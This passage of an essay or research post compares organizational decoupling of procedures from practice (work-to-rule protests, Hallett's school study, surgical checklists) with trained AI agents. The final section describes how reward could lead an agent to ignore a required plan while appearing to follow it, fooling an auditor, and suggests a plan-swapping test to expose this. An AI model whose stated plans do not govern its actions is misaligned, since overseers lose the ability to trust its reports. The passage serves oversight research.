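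Work-to-rule protests, in which employees follow every regulation exactly and do nothing extra, also support Suchman's view, because output falls. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes Paris taxi drivers who protested by obeying the entire traffic code, which brought the centre of the city to a standstill. Normal traffic had depended on drivers judging which rules mattered. These protests are extreme examples of the loss from strict execution in the earlier break-even calculation. They probably exaggerate it, because protesters want to cause disruption and can choose the most obstructive interpretation of each rule.

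Suchman's argument is most convincing for details that a plan can reasonably leave to the person doing the work. A nurse who checks the oximeter without announcing it may be using the checklist sensibly. But people can adapt a plan and still report honestly what they did, so the argument does not justify recording an introduction that never happened. That would mislead the surgeon or hospital manager who relies on the record.

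### When a school enforced its own rules

If informal practices help people do their jobs, an organization that suddenly enforces its formal rules may cause harm. *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) examines this at an urban elementary school in the United States. Accountability was already official policy there, but teachers were used to running their classrooms largely as they saw fit. A new principal took the policy seriously and began to monitor their work closely. Hallett calls this "recoupling", meaning bringing practice back into line with formal rules.

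In the turmoil that followed, teachers lost the routines and shared expectations that had given their work meaning, a state Hallett calls "epistemic distress", and many turned against the principal. This study of one school shows that enforcing a rule can do harm even when most people accept its purpose, though it doesn't show that decoupling had been better for the pupils. The principal imposed tighter control on the teachers, whereas the children's hospital worked with its staff to change the checklist. That may help explain why the hospital had more success, although the two cases differ in many other ways.

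### What carries over to trained models

Organizations decouple their written procedures from their work to keep their legitimacy and avoid inspection. A model in training has no such motive, but reward can produce a similar gap by making successful shortcuts more common. Outcome rewards may not protect plans, even though Meyer and Rowan expected organizations judged on results to keep their formal structures close to their work. A company judged on results can drop a procedure that doesn't help, but an agent whose developers require a plan can only ignore it. The checklist studies also show how an auditor could be misled. A checklist can be recorded as complete, and an agent's actions can match its plan, whether or not the checklist or plan had any effect. Video exposed the false ticks in Copenhagen, but exposing an unused plan would take a plan-swapping test.
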